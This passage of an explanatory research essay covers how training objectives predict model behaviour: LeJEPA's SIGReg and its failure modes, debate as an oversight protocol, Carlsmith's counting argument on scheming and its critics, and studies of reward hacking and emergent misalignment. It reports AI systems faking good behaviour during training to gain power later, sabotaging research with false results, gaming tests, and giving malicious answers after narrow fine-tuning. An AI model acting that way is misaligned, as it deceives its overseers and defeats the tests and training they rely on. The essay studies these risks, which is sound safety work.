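Their reason is that nobody knows in advance what people will use the encoder for. Suppose someone fits a linear model on its outputs, which have variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ along independent directions. Without regularization, the random error in the fitted weights is proportional to the sum of $1/\lambda_k$. Two directions with variance 1 each give a sum of 2, while variances of 1.8 and 0.2 have the same total but give a sum of 5.6, so the error is almost three times as large. Balestriero and LeCun also prove that, for a fixed total variance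 and under some regularity conditions, the isotropic Gaussian uniquely minimizes a measure of bias for predictors that average over nearby examples.

To push the outputs toward this shape, they add a term called SIGReg:

1. Draw random directions, for example 1,024, and draw new ones at every training step.
2. Project all vectors in the batch onto each direction, which gives one list of numbers per direction.
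3. Measure how far each list is from a standard bell curve, using the Epps–Pulley test,
$$N\int \big|\hat\varphi(t) - e^{-t^2/2}\big|^2\, e^{-t^2/2}\,dt, \qquad \hat\varphi(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n e^{itx_n},$$
where $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the numbers in the list.
4. Average the results over the directions.

A distribution that matches the bell curve along every direction must be the isotropic Gaussian. The best constant output is zero, for which the integral is $0.41N$, or about 105 for a batch of 256. For a batch drawn from an isotropic Gaussian, the integral averages about 1.06. The full loss is a weighted sum of SIGReg and the squared distance between each view's vector and the average vector of the image's large crops, with recommended weights of 0.05 and 0.95. The method uses no predictor, EMA target or stop-gradient.

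Balestriero and LeCun claim that this eliminates collapse by construction. They trained about 50 architectures from eight families on a ten-category subset of ImageNet, and all reached 91.5% to 95% in the linear test. Their highest reported ImageNet result is 79%, for a ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer. Unlike SimSiam's loss, theirs also tracks accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 85% across many settings and nearly 99% after a correction for the weight on SIGReg.

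LeJEPA's results are mixed against I-JEPA, an image model that relies on an EMA target and a stop-gradient, although Balestriero and LeCun write that their models consistently outperform it. Averaged over eight datasets with all labels available, their ViT-L scored 79.5% and their ConvNeXt 77.6%, compared with 78.5% for I-JEPA and 80.7% for an improved version of it. The improved I-JEPA also had the highest average of these four models with one or ten labeled examples per class. LeJEPA's advantage is that it uses less compute, since both of its models trained for 100 epochs instead of 300 and the ViT-L has half as many parameters as I-JEPA.

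### Where LeJEPA's guarantee stops

The proof concerns encoders whose outputs really are isotropic Gaussian. Later work found several reasons why a low training loss doesn't ensure this.

SIGReg can fail to detect missing dimensions. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) built batches of 256 vectors in 64 dimensions, confined them to 48 dimensions and adjusted them to minimize SIGReg. The test accepted every such batch as Gaussian, and the batches scored better than real Gaussian samples. It also accepted 90% of batches confined to 32 dimensions.

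Their explanation compares two sources of variation. If the vectors fill only $r$ of $d$ dimensions, the variance along a random direction differs between directions, with a variance of $2(d-r)/(r(d+2))$. For $r = 48$ and $d = 64$ that is 0.010. But the measured variance of a true Gaussian sample also fluctuates, by about $2/N$, which is 0.008 for a batch of 256, so the missing dimensions are hard to tell from sampling noise. Increasing the batch to 1,024 helps because it reduces the noise to 0.002, while using more directions does not.

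These batches were artificial, so they show what the loss permits rather than what training produces. Das and Chaudhari also measured LeJEPA encoders during training and found that the effective number of dimensions stayed well below the full number throughout.

They also found a conflict inside the loss. The agreement term is proportional to $\sum_i \rho_i^2 D_i$, where $\rho_i$ is the length of image $i$'s vectors and $D_i$ is how much the directions of its views disagree. Suppose two images have disagreements of 0.1 and 0.4 and the available lengths are 1 and 2. The sum is 0.8 if the more consistent image gets the longer vector, and 1.7 if the other image does. The agreement term is therefore lower when images whose views disagree more have shorter vectors. In an isotropic Gaussian, length and direction are independent, so the two terms conflict, and the minimum of the full loss need not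 be the distribution that the theorem identifies as best.

Das and Chaudhari doubt the recommendation too, because it protects against the worst possible task and real tasks have structure. When they enforced the right distributions of lengths and directions separately, accuracy on a 100-category subset of ImageNet rose from 78.9% to 81.0%. When they also required independence, accuracy rose only to 80.0%. They prove that dropping the independence requirement can't cause collapse, provided the outputs match the other two distributions.

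It also matters where the penalty is applied. LeJEPA applies SIGReg after a projector, which users normally discard after training. According to *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), adding a second SIGReg term at the encoder's own output made that output look much more Gaussian by several diagnostics but left its variance concentrated in a few directions.

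A penalty whose minimum excludes collapse may still push too weakly against it when the outputs are nearly collapsed. *VISReg* (2026) points out that SIGReg's gradient fades as the outputs collapse. In the formula above, once the outputs are close together, the push on them is proportional to their spread. The square root in VICReg's variance term keeps the push near full strength until the spread falls to about 0.01. VISReg therefore restores a variance term to control scale and uses random projections only for shape.

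LeJEPA does collapse in practice. *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (2026) reports that it collapsed frequently with the usual alterations of the data, while DINO, in which one network learns from a slow-moving teacher copy, stayed stable. LeJEPA needed a different way of making views. Possible causes are fading gradients and views that disagree strongly, which increase the penalty for spreading the outputs.

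Comparisons of accuracy don't settle which approach is better. These are the ImageNet linear-test scores that Das and Chaudhari list for the same architecture, a ViT-B/16, after 400 epochs:

| Method | How it avoids collapse | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| iBOT | teacher copy and stop-gradient | 79.8% |
| DINO | teacher copy and stop-gradient | 78.2% |
| PolarReg (Das and Chaudhari) | explicit penalty | 76.7% |
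| VISReg | explicit penalty | 75.7% |

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) reports the opposite ranking. In a matched ImageNet comparison, LeJEPA scored 0.865 on identifying an image's class, ahead of iBOT at 0.741 and DINO at 0.666. The comparison reduced every model to 64 dimensions, using LeJEPA's own trained projector for LeJEPA and principal components for the others, which may favor LeJEPA.

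Many researchers now combine the two approaches. *LeVLJEPA* (2026), which trains on images paired with text, uses LeJEPA's loss with a predictor and a stop-gradient and describes them as complementary. In *Drive vs. Decay*, adding SIGReg to I-JEPA raised the effective number of output dimensions from 107 to 186. Changing the predictor instead did better, and making both changes did best.

PolarReg itself contains a stop-gradient. At each step it computes a target position for every vector and pulls the vector toward that target, which it treats as fixed. Unlike BYOL's update, PolarReg's is zero exactly when the gradients of the two explicit penalties are zero.

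### Debate

In alignment, the wanted result is often a true answer to a question that people can't check by themselves. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game for finding such answers in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a human judge picks the winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The hope is that honest play wins at the game's equilibrium, the pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own.

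Suppose a debater claims a false total for 1,024 numbers and the judge has time to look up only one of them. The honest opponent asks for the subtotals of the two halves. If they add up to the false total, at least one must be wrong, and the opponent points out a wrong one. After ten rounds the dispute is about a single number, which the judge checks. Irving and colleagues proved that, with optimal play, a judge with limited time could settle any problem solvable with limited memory (the class PSPACE). With a single adviser, the judge could settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check (the class NP).

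Optimal play in debate may need unlimited computing power. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a resulting problem in which a dishonest debater can present a long argument with a flaw somewhere in it, and the honest debater may know the conclusion is false but be unable to find the flaw.

Factoring is an example. A quick test can show that a number with hundreds of digits isn't prime without revealing any factor. Suppose a debater claims that such a number has no factor below its square root, then splits the range into halves and claims that neither half contains one. The honest opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but identifying the false claim in every round would mean factoring the number. The opponent could present the quick test instead. In other disputes, the honest debater may have no such shortcut and lose to the liar.

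Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) changed the rules of debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true, without having to find a flaw. The prover then picks an estimate and argues that it is too high or too low. If the number above has one factor in the range, the estimator can give each half of the range a 50% chance of containing no factor. A prover who also can't locate the factor can't show that either estimate is wrong.

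"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, under a stability assumption. Roughly, the conclusion of the honest argument must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. It is unknown whether important real questions have arguments like that.

Even a perfect protocol doesn't ensure that training reaches the equilibrium. In one simple game, one player picks a number $x$ to minimize $xy$ and the other picks $y$ to maximize it. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. If both players take simultaneous gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies $x^2 + y^2$ by 1.01, so they spiral outward and after 100 steps are 64% further from the equilibrium than when they started. Debate training differs from this game, but it also has two learners with opposed rewards.

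Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) address this in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a given setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by producing false results. It rests on four claims:

- training has made the agent good at the debate game;
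- an agent that is good at the game is mostly honest;
- the agent won't become much less honest during deployment, because training continues;
- the setting can tolerate some errors.

The first claim depends on the training path, because the sketch requires guarantees about exploration. Without them, an agent that never tries a winning honest argument, by accident or on purpose, could stop improving far from the equilibrium. The sketch treats these guarantees as an open research problem.

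A reward plateau early in training is hard to interpret. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with a language model as the judge. One model, Alice, solves problems, and another, Bob, assesses the solutions. Bob's reward leveled off early. To test whether Bob could do better, the researchers froze Alice and trained only Bob, using the true answers. When they rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, Bob's reward kept rising, but slowly. A plateau in the original game may therefore reflect the difficulty of persuading the judge as much as the approach of an equilibrium. Training a new opponent against a frozen debater gives a partial check, since any improvement it finds shows that the original pair had not reached equilibrium.

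### Correct labels and a worse model

BYOL's objective has a useless optimum, yet training produces a good model. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) found the reverse, where the objective has a good optimum but training produces a bad model. They gave a language model tasks with an added instruction that encouraged gaming the evaluation, discarded every response that did so, and trained the model to give the remaining honest responses to the same tasks without the instruction.

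A model that reproduces the honest responses would get the best score on this training data. But the trained model gamed its tests more often than before, and this could happen even on new tasks from the same distribution. Azarbal and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning before the answers, which discussed gaming more than usual because of the deleted instruction, even when the final answer was honest. The filter checked only the outcome, so this reasoning stayed in the responses and the update strengthened it along with everything else.

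Correct rewards don't usually backfire the way flawed ones can. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), 150 steps of policy gradient on an exact reward for a model's explanations raised its true score on new cases from 0.731 to 0.871, averaged over two runs. With one weaker checker, the model learned to cite many more features than a decision depended on, which satisfied the checker automatically. Rewarding only the outcome produced no learning signal in 137 of 150 steps, and the true score drifted down to 0.714.

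If an objective's optimum is good, we can therefore predict that the model will behave acceptably, provided that training gets close to the optimum and new situations resemble the training data. Further optimization is also not a concern in itself, whereas it is with an objective like SimSiam's. But in the perfect-labels experiment, a forecaster could not have foreseen the result from the labels or the optimum, and would have had to read the reasoning in the training data.

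## When many different models reach the optimum equally well

Many models may reach the best possible training score and still behave differently afterwards. If so, knowing that training will reach the optimum isn't enough to predict which model it will produce.

### Same loss, different usefulness

Suppose an encoder gives four photographs, two of cats and two of dogs, the vectors (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). A contrastive loss depends on how far apart the vectors of different photographs are, but not on which photograph gets which vector, so every way of assigning these four vectors gives the same loss. If the cats get (1, 1) and (1, −1), a straight line separates them from the dogs, and a linear classifier can label all four photographs correctly. If the cats get (1, 1) and (−1, −1), no straight line separates them, and the best linear classifier gets one photograph wrong.

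*Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. If each view reveals which input it came from and the vectors have few dimensions compared with the number of inputs, then for any encoder there is another with an equal or lower loss whose vectors are almost useless for telling the classes apart.

They also ran an experiment in which each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the first few entries determine the label. Each view keeps those entries and multiplies the others by a random number between 0 and 1, which should teach the encoder to ignore them. But shrinking a number doesn't change its sign, so an encoder can recover the original input from any view and map each input to any vector.

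| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| a perfect solution | 4.939 | 100% |
| a spurious solution | 4.939 | 50% |
| small neural network, trained | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| same network, trained with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| linear encoder, trained | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The models in the first two rows both reach the global optimum, but the accuracy of one is no better than guessing. The linear encoder has the worst loss and nearly the best accuracy, because a linear function can't assign vectors to inputs arbitrarily. Weight decay changed the network's loss by 0.001 and its accuracy by 15 points.

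The same thing happens with images. Saunshi and colleagues added a few pseudorandom pixels to each picture in CIFAR-10, so that every altered view of a picture identified the original. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer reached a much lower loss than a ResNet-18 but classified the pictures at close to chance, while the ResNet-18 ignored the extra pixels and did well. Ordinary training may resemble this situation, because even with standard alterations and no added pixels, a classifier could tell which of 5,000 pictures in the same category a view came from more than 99.5% of the time.

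Some of what people credit to the objective is therefore due to the architecture. HaoChen and Ma (2022) proved in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* that an encoder of limited capacity recovers the groupings in the data that suit its architecture and ignores many others. According to *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026), if the training samples aren't diverse enough, the contrastive objective fails to recover the structure behind the data however many samples there are, unless the architecture restricts the possible solutions.

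### Carlsmith's counting argument

In AI safety, the problem is that a model could behave well throughout training for the wrong reasons. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith examined whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training to gain power later, and he called such systems schemers. He assumed a model that pursues goals and understands that it is being trained, and asked which goals it would have. An *episode* is the stretch of activity whose outcome the reward depends on. His argument has four steps.

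1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get a high reward. It has to want the task done, or want the reward, or want something that closely tracks one of them.
2. A schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the episode. Suppose a model wants as many telescopes as possible to exist in a hundred years. It has a reason to do well on every training task, because a low score might lead an update to change that goal. This step assumes that scoring well really does protect the goal.
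3. In this sense, more schemers than non-schemers get a high reward.
4. Other things equal, training should therefore produce a schemer.

Carlsmith didn't endorse the argument in this form. Like the power-seeking theorems, it treats a larger number of possibilities as a higher probability, and he pointed out that this requires some reason to think training picks models in proportion to their number. He preferred what he called the hazy version, which says that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get a high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training wouldn't select one. He admitted that this was "not especially principled", but thought that most other arguments for scheming relied on some version of it. He also noted that a schemer has to do extra reasoning about when to behave well, which training may disfavor.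 His overall estimate of the probability of scheming was about 25% for models that meet his assumptions.

### The same argument applied to addition

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in a 2024 essay on their AI Optimists blog, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They applied the same steps to *overfitting*, where a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. A network that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new examples. By this reasoning, more networks overfit than generalize, so training should produce one that overfits.

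Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. The training set had 992 problems. On the other 99,999,000 or so, a function can give any of the 19,999 answers and still have a perfect training score. A function drawn at random from those with perfect training scores would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each unseen problem right, so it would get about 5,000 of them right on average. Functions that get more than half of them right are so rare that ordinary high-precision software rounds their share to zero. Trained networks nevertheless generalize to new addition problems.

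Networks generalize even though they are able to overfit. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for doing badly on held-out examples. The resulting networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gets 50%. Although their weights were often close to those of normally trained networks, the normally trained networks scored 98.5%.

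Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possible outcomes are equally likely when nobody has a reason to favor one. The rule gives different answers depending on how one describes the possibilities. Bertrand's paradox, which *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, applies to AI goals, is a standard illustration. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle and then a random chord. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is

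- 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the circle;
- 1/2 if it crosses a random radius at a random point, at a right angle;
- 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle.

The correct answer depends on how the chord is drawn. The post also gives an example from biology. Only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, but legs are common because evolution favors them.

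Belrose and Pope concluded that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their parody shows that counting possible behaviors gives wrong forecasts. This supports only part of their conclusion, because it removes a reason to expect schemers without providing a reason to expect honest models.

Carlsmith replied with an analogy in which Bob lives in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants and about a hundred others. Someone who knows only that Bob ate out should take seriously the possibility that he ate Chinese food. Suppose Bob also spent an afternoon at one of the town's hundred golf courses, although it has a thousand cinemas. We can infer that he has preferences, but we learn little about his taste in food. Similarly, the fact that networks don't overfit shows that training favors some kinds of solution. To conclude that it disfavors schemers, one has to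 say which property it favors and show that schemers lack it. Simplicity is the usual candidate, and people disagree about whether a schemer's goal would be simpler.

Part of the dispute is about what a goal is. The counting argument is most natural if a model stores its goal in a separate place, which could hold any goal without affecting the rest. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce such a model, since keeping a system ready for every possible goal is inefficient. They also argue that an internal objective may not describe how a system behaves. Their example is a hospital planner that gets many operation plans from a language model and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to cause a malpractice suit. With more plans to choose from, it would start to pick ones that fool the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate,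 but it wouldn't start blackmailing the hospital's management. Carlsmith answered that people do act on goals they represent explicitly, for example when someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there, and that an equally strategic AI would too.

### Adding data to break a tie

Designers can often break a tie with more varied data. Placing the coin randomly in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to make the CoinRun agent get the coin instead of running to the end of the level. A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that the agent didn't learn some strange rule that also fitted the new episodes, though it could have.

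Steven Byrnes replied that this remedy may not work against a schemer. An agent that runs to the end of the level fails when the coin moves, so the new episodes lower its score. A capable schemer gives the right answer to every training problem, including new ones, to protect its goal. Extra problems therefore don't distinguish it from an honest model. Byrnes limited the point to systems that can already plan and deceive well, and he didn't think it described CoinRun agents.

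His reply also changes what we can conclude from the addition example. Among ordinary networks, more data keeps ruling out the ones that overfit. But if an honest model and a schemer both get every training problem right, which one training produces depends entirely on inductive bias.

### Counting parameter settings

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed that the overfitting argument fails but thought the count should be over settings of the weights rather than functions. His reason was that training chooses weights, and many different settings can compute the same function.

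A very small network shows how much this matters. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$ and 0 otherwise. The training data contains three of the four possible inputs, (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), all with a correct output of 0. Two functions fit this data, one that always outputs 0 and one that outputs 1 only for the unseen input (1, 1). Weighting the two functions equally gives each a probability of 1/2. But if $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution and only the draws that fit the training data are kept, about 95% of them compute the constant function. The other function requires $w_1$ and $w_2$ to each be at most $-b$ while their sum is greater than $-b$, and few draws satisfy this.

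In larger networks, a function that uses few of the parts leaves the weights of the others free to take many values, so more weight settings tend to produce simple functions than complex ones. By this count, a network that adds correctly can be far more likely than one that memorizes 992 sums, even though there are vastly more memorizing functions.

Hubinger argued that a count of this kind may still favor schemers, using the example of computer programs written as random bits. Suppose that 12 specific bits are needed to write down the designers' goal, 10 specific bits are enough to say "pursue some long-term goal", and 5 more bits say which one. A random string has a 1 in 4,096 chance of starting with the 12 bits and a 1 in 1,024 chance of starting with the 10 bits, which any 5 bits can follow. Schemers are then four times as likely as models with the designers' goal, although each particular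 schemer, at 15 bits, is less likely. The conclusion depends on the assumption that specifying "some long-term goal" takes fewer bits than specifying the designers' goal, which Hubinger thinks is plausible but acknowledges one could contest.

Belrose replied that results about programs on an idealized computer don't carry over to neural networks. Hubinger said he used the formalism mainly to show where the overfitting argument went wrong. He was happy to count settings of a real network's weights, but didn't think anyone understood them well enough to do so effectively. Turner, who had criticized the same arguments, said this was basically his own position. So the two sides agree on what to count, and that nobody can currently count it for schemers. Carlsmith's 25% and Belrose and Pope's 0.1% are both judgments made without that count.

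### Does gradient descent pick the largest share?

Even a correct count would help only if training tends to end at solutions that many weight settings produce. Chris Mingard and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021). SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on small random batches of the training data. The Bayesian sampler here repeatedly draws random weights and keeps the draws that fit the training data, without any training. It therefore finds each function that fits the data in proportion to the share of settings that compute it, as in the example above.

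For a real network, almost no random draw fits the data, so Mingard and colleagues approximated the shares mathematically. They then trained networks many times on small classification tasks and recorded how often each function came out. The two sets of probabilities were strongly correlated, and both favored functions that made few errors on new data. The remaining differences depended on training settings.

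If this also holds for large models, a forecaster could ignore most of the training process and predict from the optima alone, weighting each well-scoring solution by how many parameter settings produce it. But the experiments used small networks and one fixed task, while developers train a frontier model in several stages on changing objectives.

### High and low path dependence

Hubinger distinguished two kinds of training in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. Training has *low path dependence* if different runs end up with essentially the same model, regardless of what they learn first. It has *high path dependence* if early accidents determine the result. Counting settings can be a good forecasting method when path dependence is low, but when it is high, a forecaster has to work out the order in which a model learns things.

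That order could matter a lot for scheming. A model might acquire the goal its designers want before it understands that it is being trained, and then have no reason to pretend. Or it might understand its training while its goal is still crude, and start to score well for the sake of that goal. Carlsmith's report includes two arguments of this kind that don't rely on counting alone. In the first, a model picks up a long-term goal for unrelated reasons and might start scheming once it understands its situation. In the second, the model already understands its situation, and training might raise its score fastest by making its existing goal more long-term, because that takes a smaller change than installing the goal the designers want.

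Training can be highly path-dependent even when the resulting models have nearly identical test scores. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of their final layer and the order of the training examples. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On cases such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Knowing the task, the architecture and the standard test score would not have been enough to predict which rule a given copy had learned.

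Mingard's and McCoy's results are compatible, because a sampler that picks solutions in proportion to their share of parameter settings would also give varied results if several solutions had similar shares. If path dependence were high, how often runs reach each solution would differ from those shares in a way that depends on what happened early in training.

### Broad and narrow misalignment

Recent experiments on *emergent misalignment* study a tie of this kind in large language models. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. A model can fit such training data by becoming harmful only on the training topic or by becoming harmful in general. The general solution fits the data no better, but training tends to produce it. Experts failed to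 predict this result in a survey registered before it was known.

Soligo, Edward Turner (not the author of the essays on reward) and colleagues (2026) asked why in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They first showed that the narrow solution exists. In an earlier report on the work, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, they fine-tuned models on bad medical advice and added a KL divergence penalty for changing the models' answers on other topics. These models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally.

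They then compared the two solutions on *efficiency*, meaning how large a change to the model's weights is needed to fit the training data to a given degree, and *stability*, meaning how well the solution withstands small disturbances to that change. The general solution did better on both.

A model with two numbers shows why efficiency can decide the result. Let $u$ be a change that makes the model harmful on every topic, and $m$ a change that affects medical questions only. Suppose the original model already has a strong general tendency that $u$ can draw on, so that each unit of $u$ has three times the effect of a unit of $m$. The training data covers only medicine and requires a total effect of 1, so the loss is

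$$L(u,m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(3u + m - 1)^2.$$

Every pair with $3u + m = 1$ is a global optimum. The purely narrow one is $u = 0$, $m = 1$, and the purely general one is $u = 1/3$, $m = 0$. Gradient descent from zero always moves $u$ three times as fast as $m$ and stops at $u = 0.3$, $m = 0.1$. Harm on other topics is $3u = 0.9$, so 90% of the trained behavior spreads to questions on topics absent from the training data. Adding a penalty on $(3u)^2$, which plays the role of the KL term, leaves $u = 0$, $m = 1$ as the only optimum. Without the penalty, the original model's structure determines which optimum gradient descent reaches.

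Real language models are harder to interpret, because nobody knows in advance which general tendencies a model has or how strong they are. But two later studies support the idea that the starting model matters. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used a model's internal activations on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how misaligned its answers to those questions would be afterward. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment in a synthetic dataset spread more from tasks the original model had learned well, though the comparison had only six data points.

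Zhang and colleagues also looked for path dependence by trying different learning schedules on one narrow dataset. They found no run that fitted the training data as well and was clearly better aligned on other topics. On that dataset, the result seems to depend much more on the starting model than on the path training takes from it. But such a search can miss solutions, and the KL experiments show that a narrow solution existed at least for medical advice.

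These results also qualify Belrose and Pope's claim that deep learning is strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want. A commenter on their essay objected that developers have instead become good at guessing how networks generalize, and change the data when a guess is wrong. Emergent misalignment fits the commenter's description better, since the same bias toward general solutions that lets a network learn addition from 992 examples also led models trained on bad medical advice to behave harmfully on other topics.

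The KL penalty worked because Soligo and colleagues could state the difference between the two solutions and measure it on questions outside medicine. Against a schemer, developers would need a test on which it behaves differently from an honest model, and a capable schemer would try to pass any test it recognized.

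## Does stronger optimization bring models closer to the optimum?

Both sides of the argument accept that a trained model almost never reaches the exact optimum of its objective. They disagree about whether the gap shrinks as developers train for longer, build larger models and start from more capable ones. If it does, a prediction based on the optimum could be wrong about one generation of models and right about a later one. If the gap shrinks only under some update rules, or if scale sometimes widens it, forecasters will have to keep studying the training process however capable models become.

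### Wrong rewards on rare outputs

Policy gradient reinforces what the model samples, so an exploit that the model almost never tries has little chance to grow. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that wrong rewards on rare outputs hardly matter even when every update uses the exact gradient, to which all possible outputs contribute.

Their model answers a single prompt with one of a finite number of outputs. Each output $y$ has a fixed feature vector $\phi(y)$, and the model produces it with a probability $\pi(y)$ proportional to $e^{\langle \phi(y), \theta\rangle}$. The exponent is the output's *logit*. If the feature vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, training changes each logit at the speed

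$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where $r(y)$ is the output's reward and $V$ is the model's current average reward. An output gains ground quickly only if it beats the average and the model already produces it often.

Now take two runs from the same starting weights, one trained on the true reward and one on a proxy reward that differs from it only for some set of outputs $Z$. Write $\pi_0(Z)$ for the total probability of those outputs at the start, $\Delta$ for the largest difference between the two rewards and $B$ for the length of the longest feature vector. Shang and colleagues prove that if

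$$\pi_0(Z) \leq \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}},$$

then up to training time $T$ the two models never differ by more than $\epsilon$ in the probability they give to any group of outputs.

Rewards in this model lie between −1 and 1, so $\Delta$ is at most 2. With $\Delta = 2$, $B = 1$ and a tolerance of 0.01, the condition becomes $\pi_0(Z) \leq 0.01\,e^{-10T}$. The total initial probability of the wrongly rewarded outputs must then be at most about $4.5 \times 10^{-7}$ for a training time of 1, and about $2 \times 10^{-11}$ for a training time of 2. Each extra unit of time divides this limit by about 22,000.

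The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model can violate it without going wrong. Suppose the feature vectors are at right angles, all outputs are rare, and a proxy gives 1 to one useless output and −1 to all the others. If the useless output starts at $4.5 \times 10^{-7}$, it needs more than a million units of time to reach a share of 1%, but the theorem's guarantee lasts for only the first unit. The bound is this loose partly because it also covers outputs whose features overlap with those of common outputs, and these can grow much faster. Some overlap is normal in a neural network.

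The theorem is therefore compatible with the view that errors in the reward matter more as training goes on, but it doesn't give a point in training by which they will matter. In the theorem, the starting model is also as important as the length of training. A more capable model, or one trained on a lot of text about cheating on tests, may start with a much larger share of exploits, in which case the guarantee never applies.

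Evidence from real language models is weaker. Shang and colleagues trained four small models, each with 13 different reward models, and looked for an accuracy measure that would predict which reward model gave the largest improvement. The standard measure is how often the reward model ranks the preferred answer first. They ignored wrong rankings in which the worse answers scored below the trained model's average, since such answers shouldn't gain probability, and this usually improved the predictions. Giving less weight to answers that the trained model was unlikely to produce didn't help consistently. Even the better measures had correlations below 0.4 with the improvement, and some correlations were negative.

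### Mediocre outputs can hold training up

The same speed formula implies that training can stall far from the optimum. Suppose the best answer earns 1, a mediocre answer earns 0.8 and each of 90 bad answers earns −1, the rewards Shang and colleagues use in a simulation. The model starts by giving the best answer 0.1% of the time and the mediocre one 10% of the time, with the rest split equally among the bad answers.

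The average reward at the start is about −0.82. The best answer beats it by 1.82 and the mediocre answer by 1.62, but the model produces the mediocre answer a hundred times as often, so the mediocre answer's logit grows about 90 times as fast. After about 67 units of time, the model gives the mediocre answer 99% of the time, and the probability of the best answer has fallen from one in 1,000 to about one in 80,000. After 500 units, it is about one in 700,000. The average reward is now almost exactly 0.8, the same as the mediocre answer's reward, so almost nothing pushes the model away from that answer.

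If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, only the best answer beats the average. Its share then rises from the start and reaches 50% after about 500 units of time, when training on the correct reward is still moving away from the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by a mediocre output can be arbitrarily long if the best output starts out rare enough, and they call the reward error that removes this delay beneficial.

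This result depends on the feature vectors being at right angles. If the mediocre output and the best output have similar features, progress on one can carry over to the other, and the stall may not occur. If their features point in opposite directions, the stall lasts longer, and training may never reach the best output.

Shang and colleagues also looked for the effect in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Each prompt came with two formal requirements, such as starting the answer with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When the model initially met one requirement much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one under the half-point reward but could learn both under the stricter reward. When it initially met the two about equally often, it tended to learn both under either reward.

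Partial credit isn't always harmful, though. In some of the paper's runs, models learned both requirements quickly with partial credit but failed to learn them with the stricter reward. The paper also cites work in which a model that almost never gave a fully correct answer did better if it trained first on partial credit and then on a stricter reward.

Shang and colleagues assume that the best-scoring output is the one people want, but the stall doesn't depend on that. If the best-scoring output is an exploit and the mediocre-scoring one is an honest answer, the same dynamics keep the model giving the honest answer despite extra training. This protects the designers only while the exploit is rare compared with the honest answer, and they may not know whether it is.

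### Overoptimization curves

Most people who train on human feedback optimize a proxy reward increasingly hard for a while, then stop without waiting for an optimum, so they need to know what happens along the way. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of the pairs to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked both its proxy score and its gold score.

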